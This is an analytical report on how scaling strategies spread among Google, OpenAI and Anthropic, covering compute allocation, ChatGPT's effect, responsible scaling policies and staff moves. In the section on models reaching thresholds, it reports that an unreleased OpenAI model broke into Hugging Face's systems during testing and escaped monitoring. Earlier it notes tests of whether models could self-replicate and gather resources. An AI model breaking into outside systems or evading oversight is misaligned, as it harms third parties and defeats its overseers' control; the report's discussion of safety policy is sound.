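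PaLM also illustrates how little Google's two laboratories worked together. Both had spent heavily on large models, but Brain built PaLM without the benefit of DeepMind's most useful finding, which DeepMind published in the Chinchilla paper only days before Google announced PaLM. By Chinchilla's rule, the best use of PaLM's compute would have been a model of about 145 billion parameters trained on 2.9 trillion tokens. Brain's model was almost four times that size and was trained on 1.4 tokens per parameter, close to GPT-3's ratio.

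### Twenty colleagues and one supercomputer

David Luan joined OpenAI as roughly its thirtieth employee and ran engineering there, then spent about a year leading Google's work on language models and helping to lead Brain. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he recalled waking up worried every day while OpenAI was training GPT-3. Google employed the people who had invented the Transformer and had far more compute, and Shazeer was already talking about models with a trillion parameters. Luan assumed that Shazeer would build a model like GPT-3 first.

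When he moved to Google, he learned why that had not happened. Researchers at Brain bought computing time with credits in an internal market, the Brain Credit Marketplace, where supply and demand set prices. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. If 20 people held equal shares, each would control 5% of the compute, whereas OpenAI reportedly gave half or more of its compute to GPT-3.

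The arrangement suited researchers who wrote papers in groups of three or four, and it protected unfashionable ideas. But nobody was in charge of choosing a few projects and withholding resources from the rest, which Luan regarded as a research leader's main job. He said Google "would have destroyed us" if it had given Shazeer half of its TPUs.

Luan had helped run OpenAI, so his explanation reflects well on his own management. Dean had less reason to agree, because he had led the organisation Luan was criticising. When the hosts of Latent Space put the argument to Dean, he said he would "somewhat agree" and that Google had been stupid to divide its resources.

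Luan's career also directly tests whether staff moves carried OpenAI's culture to Google. He brought a belief in concentrated bets from OpenAI, and Google gave him a senior post in exactly the right area, but he could not gather enough compute behind one project. He may have helped with PaLM, which came out in the year he left to found the AI company Adept. He did not bring OpenAI's way of allocating resources to Google, because a recruit can change colleagues' beliefs much more easily than control of the chips.

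Dean also failed at first to win support for his plan for one giant model. According to Hao, he had urged his division in an internal presentation to pool the compute from its separate projects on language and multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. Google's leaders accepted the plan only after ChatGPT came out, and Dean complained that the company had missed a major opportunity.

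As head of Google Research, Dean either did not control enough compute or was unwilling to take it from his researchers without their agreement. Hao does not say which, but either would fit Luan's description of an organisation that worked by consent.

DeepMind also pursued many approaches at once. Mallaby argues that Hassabis missed ChatGPT because he backed every promising line of research, according to the summary of Mallaby's interview in Unsupervised Learning's *Unpacking DeepMind's Quest for SuperIntelligence with Demis Hassabis' Biographer*. Google's money made this a sensible policy for DeepMind, whereas OpenAI could not afford to try everything.

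### Why Google kept its chatbots private

Google's caution about releasing language models was a separate obstacle that weakened the commercial case for spending more on them. Around 2018, Google engineer Daniel De Freitas started a side project that became the chatbot Meena. His team wanted to release it, at least in a limited form like GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who worked on it. His account appears in *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a 2023 Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business.

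Shazeer joined De Freitas, and they enlarged the chatbot and renamed it LaMDA. The version Google later described in a paper had 137 billion parameters. Shazeer had also written a memo predicting that Meena could replace Google's search engine and earn trillions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. That prediction may not have appealed to executives, because advertising beside search results brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2022.

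The two men asked Google to let outside researchers try the chatbot and later to offer a public demonstration. They also got the team behind Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, to experiment with the chatbot. At the company's conference in May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed two recorded conversations in which LaMDA spoke as the planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane, but the public could not use it.

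Google had reasons for its caution. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who studied AI ethics at Google, said the company had fired her after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google denied firing her. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed publicly that LaMDA was sentient. He told the Wall Street Journal that Google had considered releasing a version that May but dropped the idea because of the controversy. Models like LaMDA also stated falsehoods with confidence, a more serious problem for a company that people rely on for facts.

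Pichai personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but would not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and started Character, whose chatbots the public could use by September 2022.

This caution better explains why Google had no ChatGPT than why it had no GPT-3. A company can train an enormous model and keep it private, as Google did with PaLM. The division of compute is a more convincing explanation for the lack of a GPT-3. But the two problems made each other worse. Without a product, nobody could point to customers when asking for more chips, and researchers who wanted to build products began to leave.

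### The turn after November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Google's management had declared a "code red", according to a New York Times report summarised in 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*. Pichai disrupted the work of several groups and moved teams to new AI products targeted for a conference in May. *Google is now the best at AI* reports that Pichai later denied declaring a code red, but there is other evidence that he reassigned teams. Fortune (2023) cites an internal memo, first reported by CNBC, that told one AI team to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT".

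A dated instruction that names a rival's product leaves little doubt about what prompted the team's work. Evidence of that kind is missing for DeepMind's decision to build Gopher.

Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google had built Bard partly on the work of De Freitas and Shazeer, who had left the company more than a year earlier. Pichai told employees that some of Google's best products had not been first to market.

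In April Google merged Brain with DeepMind under Hassabis, and Dean became Google's chief scientist. Pichai said that one team backed by Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Alba and Love, 2023). In *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023), a research engineer who had left DeepMind said that competition from OpenAI meant Google could no longer assume it would be first to build general intelligence. Sid Jayakumar, who had left after seven years at DeepMind, said the laboratory had hired senior scientists to recreate a university inside a company. He said that recreating a university was no longer the priority, and he thought the change was right, though it lowered morale among some researchers.

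Gemini, which the combined laboratory launched in December 2023, carried out Dean's idea on a larger scale. He has said the project began with a short memo arguing that Google was wasting compute and its best people by dividing them among rival projects. He described the memo to Latent Space, and it is also mentioned in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a transcript of a 2026 conversation at Google. Dean chose the name partly because the two laboratories were like twins.

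The date of this memo could change the explanation. Dean recalled that DeepMind's separate projects at the time included Chinchilla and Flamingo, which it published in March and April 2022. Oriol Vinyals, who led Gemini with Dean, thought the joint effort started in early 2023. So Dean probably wrote the memo between spring 2022 and the first weeks of 2023. The memo also seems to be different from the presentation Hao describes, which concerned only Dean's own division.

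If Dean sent the memo before ChatGPT launched and managers approved it then, Google was already moving to concentrate its resources. If managers ignored it until December 2022, or Dean wrote it after the launch, ChatGPT was the main reason for the change. Dean has suggested that Google should release the memo. Until it does, Hao's report that Dean's earlier proposal failed makes the second possibility more likely, because that proposal made much the same argument and only the circumstances had changed.

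Hiring explains very little of this turn. The people who led Gemini had spent most of their careers inside Google or DeepMind. Dean had been at Google since 1999, Vinyals had joined Brain before moving to DeepMind, and Koray Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind since its early years. Shazeer joined them when he returned to Google in 2024. None of them had worked at OpenAI. The turn fits a demonstration effect, since it came within weeks of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, existing staff carried it out, and management suddenly moved resources from other work.

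ChatGPT's lesson for Google was mostly commercial. Google already knew from its own models that more compute produced better ones. ChatGPT showed that huge numbers of people would use a chatbot despite its mistakes, and Microsoft's plans for Bing threatened the business that paid for everything else at Google. In The Transcript Desk's transcript, Shazeer explains the need to pool people and compute to build "one massive, beautiful LLM". He had believed this in 2018, but Google now stood to lose more by not doing it.

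### Would someone else have scaled?

Members of Amodei's circle at OpenAI defended their work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly by arguing that another company would soon have done the same. Luan recalls worrying about Shazeer every day, which suggests that people at OpenAI sincerely believed this. They were right that Shazeer wanted to do such work, but Google did not let him.

Hao rejects the argument because she found nobody else committing money to scaling without reservation before ChatGPT. Her two best comparisons outside Google are Meta and China.

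After GPT-3, Meta's leaders refused to give their researchers more resources, so the researchers scraped together compute themselves. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, disliked OpenAI's approach and expected it to reach its limits quickly. Even so, Meta released a model the same size as GPT-3 in May 2022.

Hao reports that in China, Alibaba and Huawei responded to GPT-3 much as Baidu did, by adding large models to their other research. But Huawei and its partners described a model with 200 billion parameters in April 2021, and Baidu described one with 260 billion that December.

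These cases support Hao's point about commitment, since none of the companies reorganised itself around language models before ChatGPT. They also show that a laboratory could train a model of GPT-3's size without that commitment. Once OpenAI had shown that the money would not be wasted, a determined group with partial support could follow within a year or two. But all of these models came after GPT-3, so they don't show what would have happened without it.

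Google's record before GPT-3 is more useful for that question, and it supports Amodei's circle more than Hao acknowledges. Google had a well-placed advocate, the necessary chips, a design for splitting huge models across them and a steady series of larger models, and lacked only a decision to go ahead. PaLM also seems to conflict with Hao's conclusion, because it was a larger training run than GPT-3 or Gopher and Google paid for it before ChatGPT. Her claim holds only because it includes the word "unqualified", since Google was still funding several rival projects at the time.

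Her claim about investors needs more qualification. FTX must have made its large investment in Anthropic before ChatGPT's release, because the exchange collapsed earlier in November 2022. But FTX was backing people who had built GPT-3, so its investment is weak evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google, left to start Inflection AI several months before ChatGPT's release. He told ITPro that the company raised $1.5 billion and built a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia chips. But $1.3 billion of the money arrived in June 2023, after investors had seen ChatGPT succeed.

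Estimates of the delay depend heavily on which models one counts. If the largest language models from any company had kept growing at the rate they did between 2017 and early 2020, a model of GPT-3's size would have appeared about a year later than it did. Google's dense models alone went from 5 billion parameters in late 2018 to 11 billion in October 2019, doubling about every ten months. At that rate, Google would have reached 175 billion around the beginning of 2023, more than two and a half years after OpenAI.

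Two models are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-2 may have encouraged Google to make T5 as large as it did. The calculation would also have been worthless if Google had decided to give Shazeer his supercomputer. Still, the calculation suggests that GPT-3 sped Google up, because PaLM was three times GPT-3's size and arrived well before the calculated date. Both figures are guesses, as is Ellen's estimate of a "few years" for a product like ChatGPT.

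For the product, Character is the most awkward case for Ellen. Two men from Google, with no background at OpenAI, had a working chatbot before GPT-3, spent years trying to release it and finally released a successor two months before ChatGPT. Leaving Google and raising money might have been harder if GPT-3 had not already made language models exciting. But they left because Google would not release their chatbot, and that frustration did not depend on OpenAI. Without OpenAI, a popular chatbot would more likely have come one to three years later than a decade later, perhaps from a company started by Google's own researchers. It is less certain that it would have caused the same panic, since Character's release did not.

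## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its counterparts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for deciding when it could safely build and release more capable models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. All three companies assumed they would keep scaling unless tests revealed a danger they couldn't handle. If former OpenAI staff spread this approach, that would support the weakest version of the influence claim, which is that they shaped how other laboratories scaled.

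### How a scaling policy works

The company names abilities that would make a model dangerous and tests its models for them. It lists the safeguards each ability would require and promises to pause if they aren't ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. The safeguards include programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests, and security measures to stop thieves from copying the model's parameters.

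Anthropic originally grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary in a database of AI rules, says that models at the time needed level 2. Models that could help make weapons or do AI research on their own would need level 3.

To guard against a model becoming dangerous between tests, Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra compute. It planned to test each time effective compute had grown fourfold, and to design the tests to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test would therefore have four times the effective compute at the next, still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

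This plan relied on forecasting, but Amodei had conceded the month before that particular abilities sometimes appeared abruptly. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that in the first year it did not design its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. It also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It dropped the fixed margin in October 2024.

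The first two people in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy both came from the scaling-law project at OpenAI. McCandlish was the company's first Responsible Scaling Officer, and Kaplan succeeded him in October 2024.

### Three companies, three policies

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its Preparedness Framework a "living document". Under the framework, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. It would not release a model still rated high after safeguards, or continue developing one still rated critical.

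Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. If a model approached one of these levels before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause its development or release, or add more precise tests.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 19 September 2023 | 18 December 2023 | 17 May 2024 |
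| Main revisions | October 2024, February 2026 | April 2025, with another rewrite announced in August 2026 | February 2025, September 2025 |
| Original rule if safeguards were missing | No training or release | No release at high risk, no further development at critical | A hold on development or release, or closer testing |
| Allowance for rivals | Since February 2026, the firm promises to delay depend on competitors | Since April 2025, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards | Since February 2025, adoption may depend on whether other companies adopt similar rules |

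The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the high and critical levels. A model at the high level needs safeguards before release, and one at the critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported criticism of that change and of the decision to take rivals' releases into account. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September.

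One reviewer, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the second version linked tests to safeguards more sensibly and took better account of models that might work against the company from inside. But the reviewer wrote that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not said how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked.

All three companies' policies now make allowances for competitors' behaviour. Even the first version of Anthropic's policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. The later allowances cover ordinary commercial competition, which is much more likely.

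### How the idea spread

Paul Christiano, who had worked on human feedback at OpenAI, left in January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, led its evaluation team, ARC Evals. In early 2023 the team tested whether versions of GPT-4 and Claude could copy themselves and gather resources without human help. It then developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy and published its own explanation of the idea a week after Anthropic's policy came out. ARC Evals later became a separate organisation called METR.

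When Anthropic announced its policy, it thanked ARC Evals and credited it with originating the wider framework. On the same day, Anthropic named Christiano as one of the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. He stepped down in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute.

Anthropic's acknowledgement is strong evidence that it got the idea from former OpenAI staff, not directly from OpenAI. Christiano and Barnes developed the framework after leaving OpenAI, and Christiano never joined Anthropic's staff. OpenAI then adopted an approach that its former employees had developed elsewhere.

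The British government spread the idea further when it asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its guidance listed nine practices, starting with "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI answered that it was developing a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" and had avoided the term "responsible scaling" because better algorithms could make models much more capable without much more scale. OpenAI was therefore responding to the existing idea, and the government's request gave it a deadline for explaining its plans.

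For Google DeepMind, the clearest documentary evidence is of government pressure. The company published its framework, which uses the British government's phrase "responsible capability scaling", four days before the next international summit, in Seoul. At that summit, 16 companies, including all three laboratories, promised to publish such policies.

Google DeepMind had also been developing the idea itself. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane, a DeepMind researcher, led a paper arguing that developers should test models for dangerous abilities and use the results in decisions about training and release. His co-authors included Christiano, Jack Clark of Anthropic and researchers from OpenAI. The laboratories' policies therefore have a shared source, which makes it harder to credit any one laboratory with the idea.

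Competition for reputation may also have helped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's responsible practices to attract staff and customers. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

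This is plausible, since safety-minded researchers are scarce and companies want to hire them. But Amodei doesn't name a company that adopted a scaling policy for this reason, and he has an interest in the story because it justifies his decision to found Anthropic. A message from a recruiter at OpenAI or Google complaining about lost candidates would be far better evidence. For now, the documents suggest that Anthropic's policy came from a network of former OpenAI staff, and that government requests were a major reason its rivals published theirs.

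None of these routes explains why the companies began scaling. OpenAI had built GPT-4 and Google had built PaLM before any of the policies existed. The policies spread a way of managing and defending a strategy the companies already had.

### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It also narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders.

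Eight days later, Anthropic applied level 3 protections to a model for the first time. It argued that a weapon-maker was more likely to trick the public model than to steal its parameters, and that few employees could carry out a theft. Even if that reasoning is right, the timing was awkward because Anthropic had loosened the standard just before it had to meet it.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic divided the policy into safety measures it expected to carry out whatever other companies did, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally.

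It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. Amodei's group had used similar reasoning at OpenAI to justify scaling early.

Anthropic kept firm promises to delay in two situations. Both concern what it calls "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

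- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safety measures and delay until it does.

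These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, or in which Anthropic cannot tell how careful its competitors are. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The promises are weakest in a close race, when a binding rule would matter most because commercial pressure is strongest.

In return, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, both Anthropic's board and its trust must approve it. If the published report on a highly capable model leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see the full version and publish a judgement.

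The dispute is about whether disclosure can replace a promise to stop. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier threshold for AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the policy and gave up its general promise to stop. In the new version, Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which a careful company stops while careless ones press on, had "not yet arisen", so no competitor had forced it to make the change.

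A forum reader asked Hatfield-Dodds, the Anthropic employee who had said he would resign over a serious violation of the policy, what could count as a violation if Anthropic would predictably change the policy once it became too burdensome. Anthropic followed the amendment procedure when it rewrote the policy, and it publicly announced the change. But being able to amend the policy gives Anthropic much more freedom than the word "commitment" suggests to most people.

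In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to make clear that it might still pause in cases the policy does not cover. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026).

### When models reached the thresholds

Two events in the summer of 2026 tested OpenAI's framework. One of the company's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Separately, OpenAI found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes both events.

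According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also began checking every token its most capable models produced in training, which added about 20% to the compute required. OpenAI had not been running these checks on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. A policy based on thresholds depends on the company knowing when a model is close to one, and OpenAI did not know this about the model that escaped.

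OpenAI then decided to rewrite the framework, most of which it had written in December 2023. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that such a model, given the right tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to break into many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. That designation required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The framework, or at least the thinking behind it, thus seems to have slowed a leading laboratory for some weeks, though the public was using Astra by October.

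Anthropic reached its own threshold in November. Under its policy, AI research counts as dramatically accelerated if AI capabilities improve at twice the expected rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, compute grows threefold in a normal year and training methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, two years of such progress would happen in one, for a gain of about 81-fold.

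In a securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of "what we expect from future models", rather than what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing. On 9 November, Anthropic had written that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold by itself.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He presented Anthropic's recent actions as voluntary first steps towards rules he wanted governments to adopt, not as steps the scaling policy required.

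Pausing releases is also different from pausing training. In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants it to slow down. His position resembles his plan after GPT-2, which was to build the models but delay their release.

### Do the policies legitimise scaling?

The main arguments date from October 2023, just before the British summit. Siméon Campos, who leads the risk-management group SaferAI, argued that the policies got risk management wrong. In established practice, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then shows it will stay below that level. Anthropic had named dangerous abilities without saying what chance of catastrophe it would accept.

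Campos also objected to the name "responsible scaling" because it implied that scaling could continue responsibly, which no one had yet shown. He feared that politicians would use the companies' promises as a reason to delay stricter rules, and suggested calling the promises "voluntary safety commitments" instead.

Christiano answered such criticism in a forum post the same month. He believed good policies would greatly reduce risk, because a company that had promised safeguards would feel pressure to build them and would be more likely to pause if it failed to do so. He thought publishing the policies would also give outsiders something specific to criticise. He expected the policies to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have serious reservations about them if he believed they made it less likely.

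He wrote that a well-enforced global pause, including limits on making chips, would reduce risk more than scaling policies would, but that it would be costly and politically difficult. He thought good scaling policies could achieve most of the benefit. As a trustee of Anthropic he was not a neutral judge, although conceding that a pause would be safer did not serve the company's interests.

Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, argued that campaigners who ask for an immediate pause have to say what would end it. A scaling policy states in advance what would cause a pause and what the company must do before resuming, so a company may accept it while the danger still seems distant.

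The third version of Anthropic's policy damages this argument more than any other. Hubinger's case depended on the company accepting the condition early and keeping to it later, when stopping would be expensive. Anthropic instead weakened the condition as its models approached the relevant abilities. Christiano's claim about pressure has held up better, since Anthropic built its level 3 safeguards and OpenAI slowed down over Astra.

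On regulation, the evidence partly favours Christiano. California and the European Union have since adopted rules that resemble the voluntary policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It was easier for lawmakers to require such policies because companies had already written them.

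Lawmakers have copied the companies' practice of publishing safety frameworks more than their promises to stop scaling under certain conditions. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose most of its contents. A company can therefore comply with the law even if its framework allows it to keep scaling whenever its rivals do.

It is harder to show that the policies delayed stronger laws. OpenAI and Google had both published scaling policies, yet in 2024 both opposed a stricter California bill, which the governor vetoed. This is evidence against the idea that such a policy makes a company support regulation. But without the policies, they would have had the same commercial reasons to oppose the bill, so their opposition does not prove Campos right either.

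Anthropic now says in its policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for independent bodies to oversee all the leading developers. In October 2026 it also promised a proposal by 15 January 2027 on the pace of AI research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

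## Staff moves and scaling strategies from 2024 to 2026

When Irving joined DeepMind in 2019, few people outside OpenAI wanted to spend heavily on one enormous language model. By 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all doing it, so a new recruit could no longer be the reason any of them committed to scaling. Senior researchers kept changing employers, however. If people carry strategies with them, these later moves should have had some visible effect on what their new employers did next.

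### Senior moves among the three laboratories

| Date | Person | From | To | Change of strategy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | Anthropic | None visible |
| August 2024 | John Schulman | OpenAI | Anthropic | None visible, and he left after about six months |
| May 2026 | Andrej Karpathy | Education work, after OpenAI and Tesla | Anthropic | A new team to speed up pretraining research |
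| June 2026 | Noam Shazeer | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Pretraining had already begun to improve faster |
| June 2026 | John Jumper | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Anthropic had already said it would do more biology |

Leike has worked at all three laboratories. He co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback while at DeepMind, and he and Sutskever later led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI. He resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. By the end of the month he was working on the same problems at Anthropic, which was also training ever larger models. Anthropic already did this kind of safety research, so he strengthened an existing programme.

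Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had developed much of the reinforcement learning behind ChatGPT. He said he joined Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He stayed only six months, so he had very little time to change the company's direction. He is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped to found.

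Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI but did not move to Anthropic directly from there. *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) reports that he joined the team that runs the main training of Claude, and Quartz (2026) reported that he would build a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. No other move in the table came with a new effort closely related to scaling.

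But Anthropic was already giving Claude a larger role in its research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. A group that began work in late May could hardly account for a change of that size across the whole company. More likely, Anthropic hired Karpathy to extend an effort it had already decided on.

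Noam Shazeer had spent years urging Google to build enormous language models. He announced on 17 June 2026 that he was leaving for OpenAI, less than two years after Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him and some of his team back, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). His move would bring Google's experience of scaling to OpenAI, the opposite direction from the influence this report examines.

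The timing can be checked against figures OpenAI published in November 2026, which give the prediction error of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

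The acceleration therefore began about four months before Shazeer's announcement. On the fitted lines, the error fell by about 0.05 in those four months, compared with about 0.07 in the previous three years. The true gap is longer because Cotra and colleagues dated each model by its release, and OpenAI must have trained it earlier. Shazeer may still influence OpenAI's future models, but the company's pretraining was already improving quickly when he joined.

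Jumper announced his departure two days after Shazeer announced his, and went to Anthropic. He had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reported that neither Jumper nor Shazeer had publicly explained his decision. Kahn, who had interviewed Jumper many times, doubted that he left for money and thought he must have seen a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic.

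Amodei had recently told Bloomberg that Anthropic intended to do more in biology, so the plan seems to have existed before it recruited Jumper. Researchers who used patents to study hiring met the same difficulty. Also, Jumper's expertise is in applying AI to science, and Anthropic already knew that larger models worked.

Senior recruits still matter. The most sought-after researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running huge experiments, and they attract other good scientists, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Outsiders can rarely see these contributions to the recipe because the laboratories now keep their recipes secret. A recruit could save a company months of failed training runs without any public sign of it.

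Influence is harder to trace when people move repeatedly. Barret Zoph, a former OpenAI vice-president, left in 2024 to help found Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and had left again by June. His knowledge of training models now comes from both companies. Leike's views on safety were formed partly at DeepMind, so it would be misleading to count everything he does at Anthropic as OpenAI's influence.

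### Counting the flow

The figures people usually quote come from SignalFire, a venture investor that tracks careers through public profiles and similar data. It reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favour.

Such ratios are easy to misread when companies differ in size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI has 2,000 engineers and Anthropic has 500, and that in one year 40 move from OpenAI to Anthropic and 5 move the other way. The ratio is eight to one, but OpenAI has lost 2% of its engineers and Anthropic 1%, so an OpenAI engineer was only twice as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer. A fast-growing company also has more jobs to fill, so it will attract more staff from all the other companies.

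SignalFire's data have other limits. People may update their profiles late or leave out their job titles, and the ratios count a junior engineer the same as the head of a research programme. Even accurate ratios could be almost useless as evidence of strategy. Payroll records would give accurate numbers, but the laboratories keep those private.

Fortune (2024) reported that of about 30 people at OpenAI who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, about 16 remained by August 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told the magazine that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". The count depends on who qualifies as a safety researcher, and it does not show where the others went.

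OpenAI lost almost half of this group and then built GPT-4.5, which was larger than its earlier models. Whatever the safety team had contributed to OpenAI's scaling in 2019, the company no longer depended on that team to stay committed to scaling.

### OpenAI goes back to pretraining

OpenAI published its measurements with an essay by Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. Amodei and Radford worked from a similar idea when they built GPT-2, and OpenAI has kept it in the almost six years since Amodei left.

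Pachocki's measure is called log-perplexity. It is the average, over all the tokens in a test text, of:

−log(probability the model gave to the correct token)

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8, then 0.5, then 0.3. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.20, and their average is about 0.71. A perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI tested its models on a part of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

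Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over that period OpenAI's models improved almost entirely through the stages of training after pretraining, including the one that taught them to reason at length before answering. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was large.

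So for nearly three years OpenAI, the laboratory most closely associated with scaling, made most of its progress by other means. It did try a larger model, GPT-4.5, which scored better than the models around it, but it did not keep increasing model size at the old pace. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which OpenAI has had one unchanging culture to pass on. A researcher who left in 2020 would have taken away a different view of where progress comes from than one who left in 2025.

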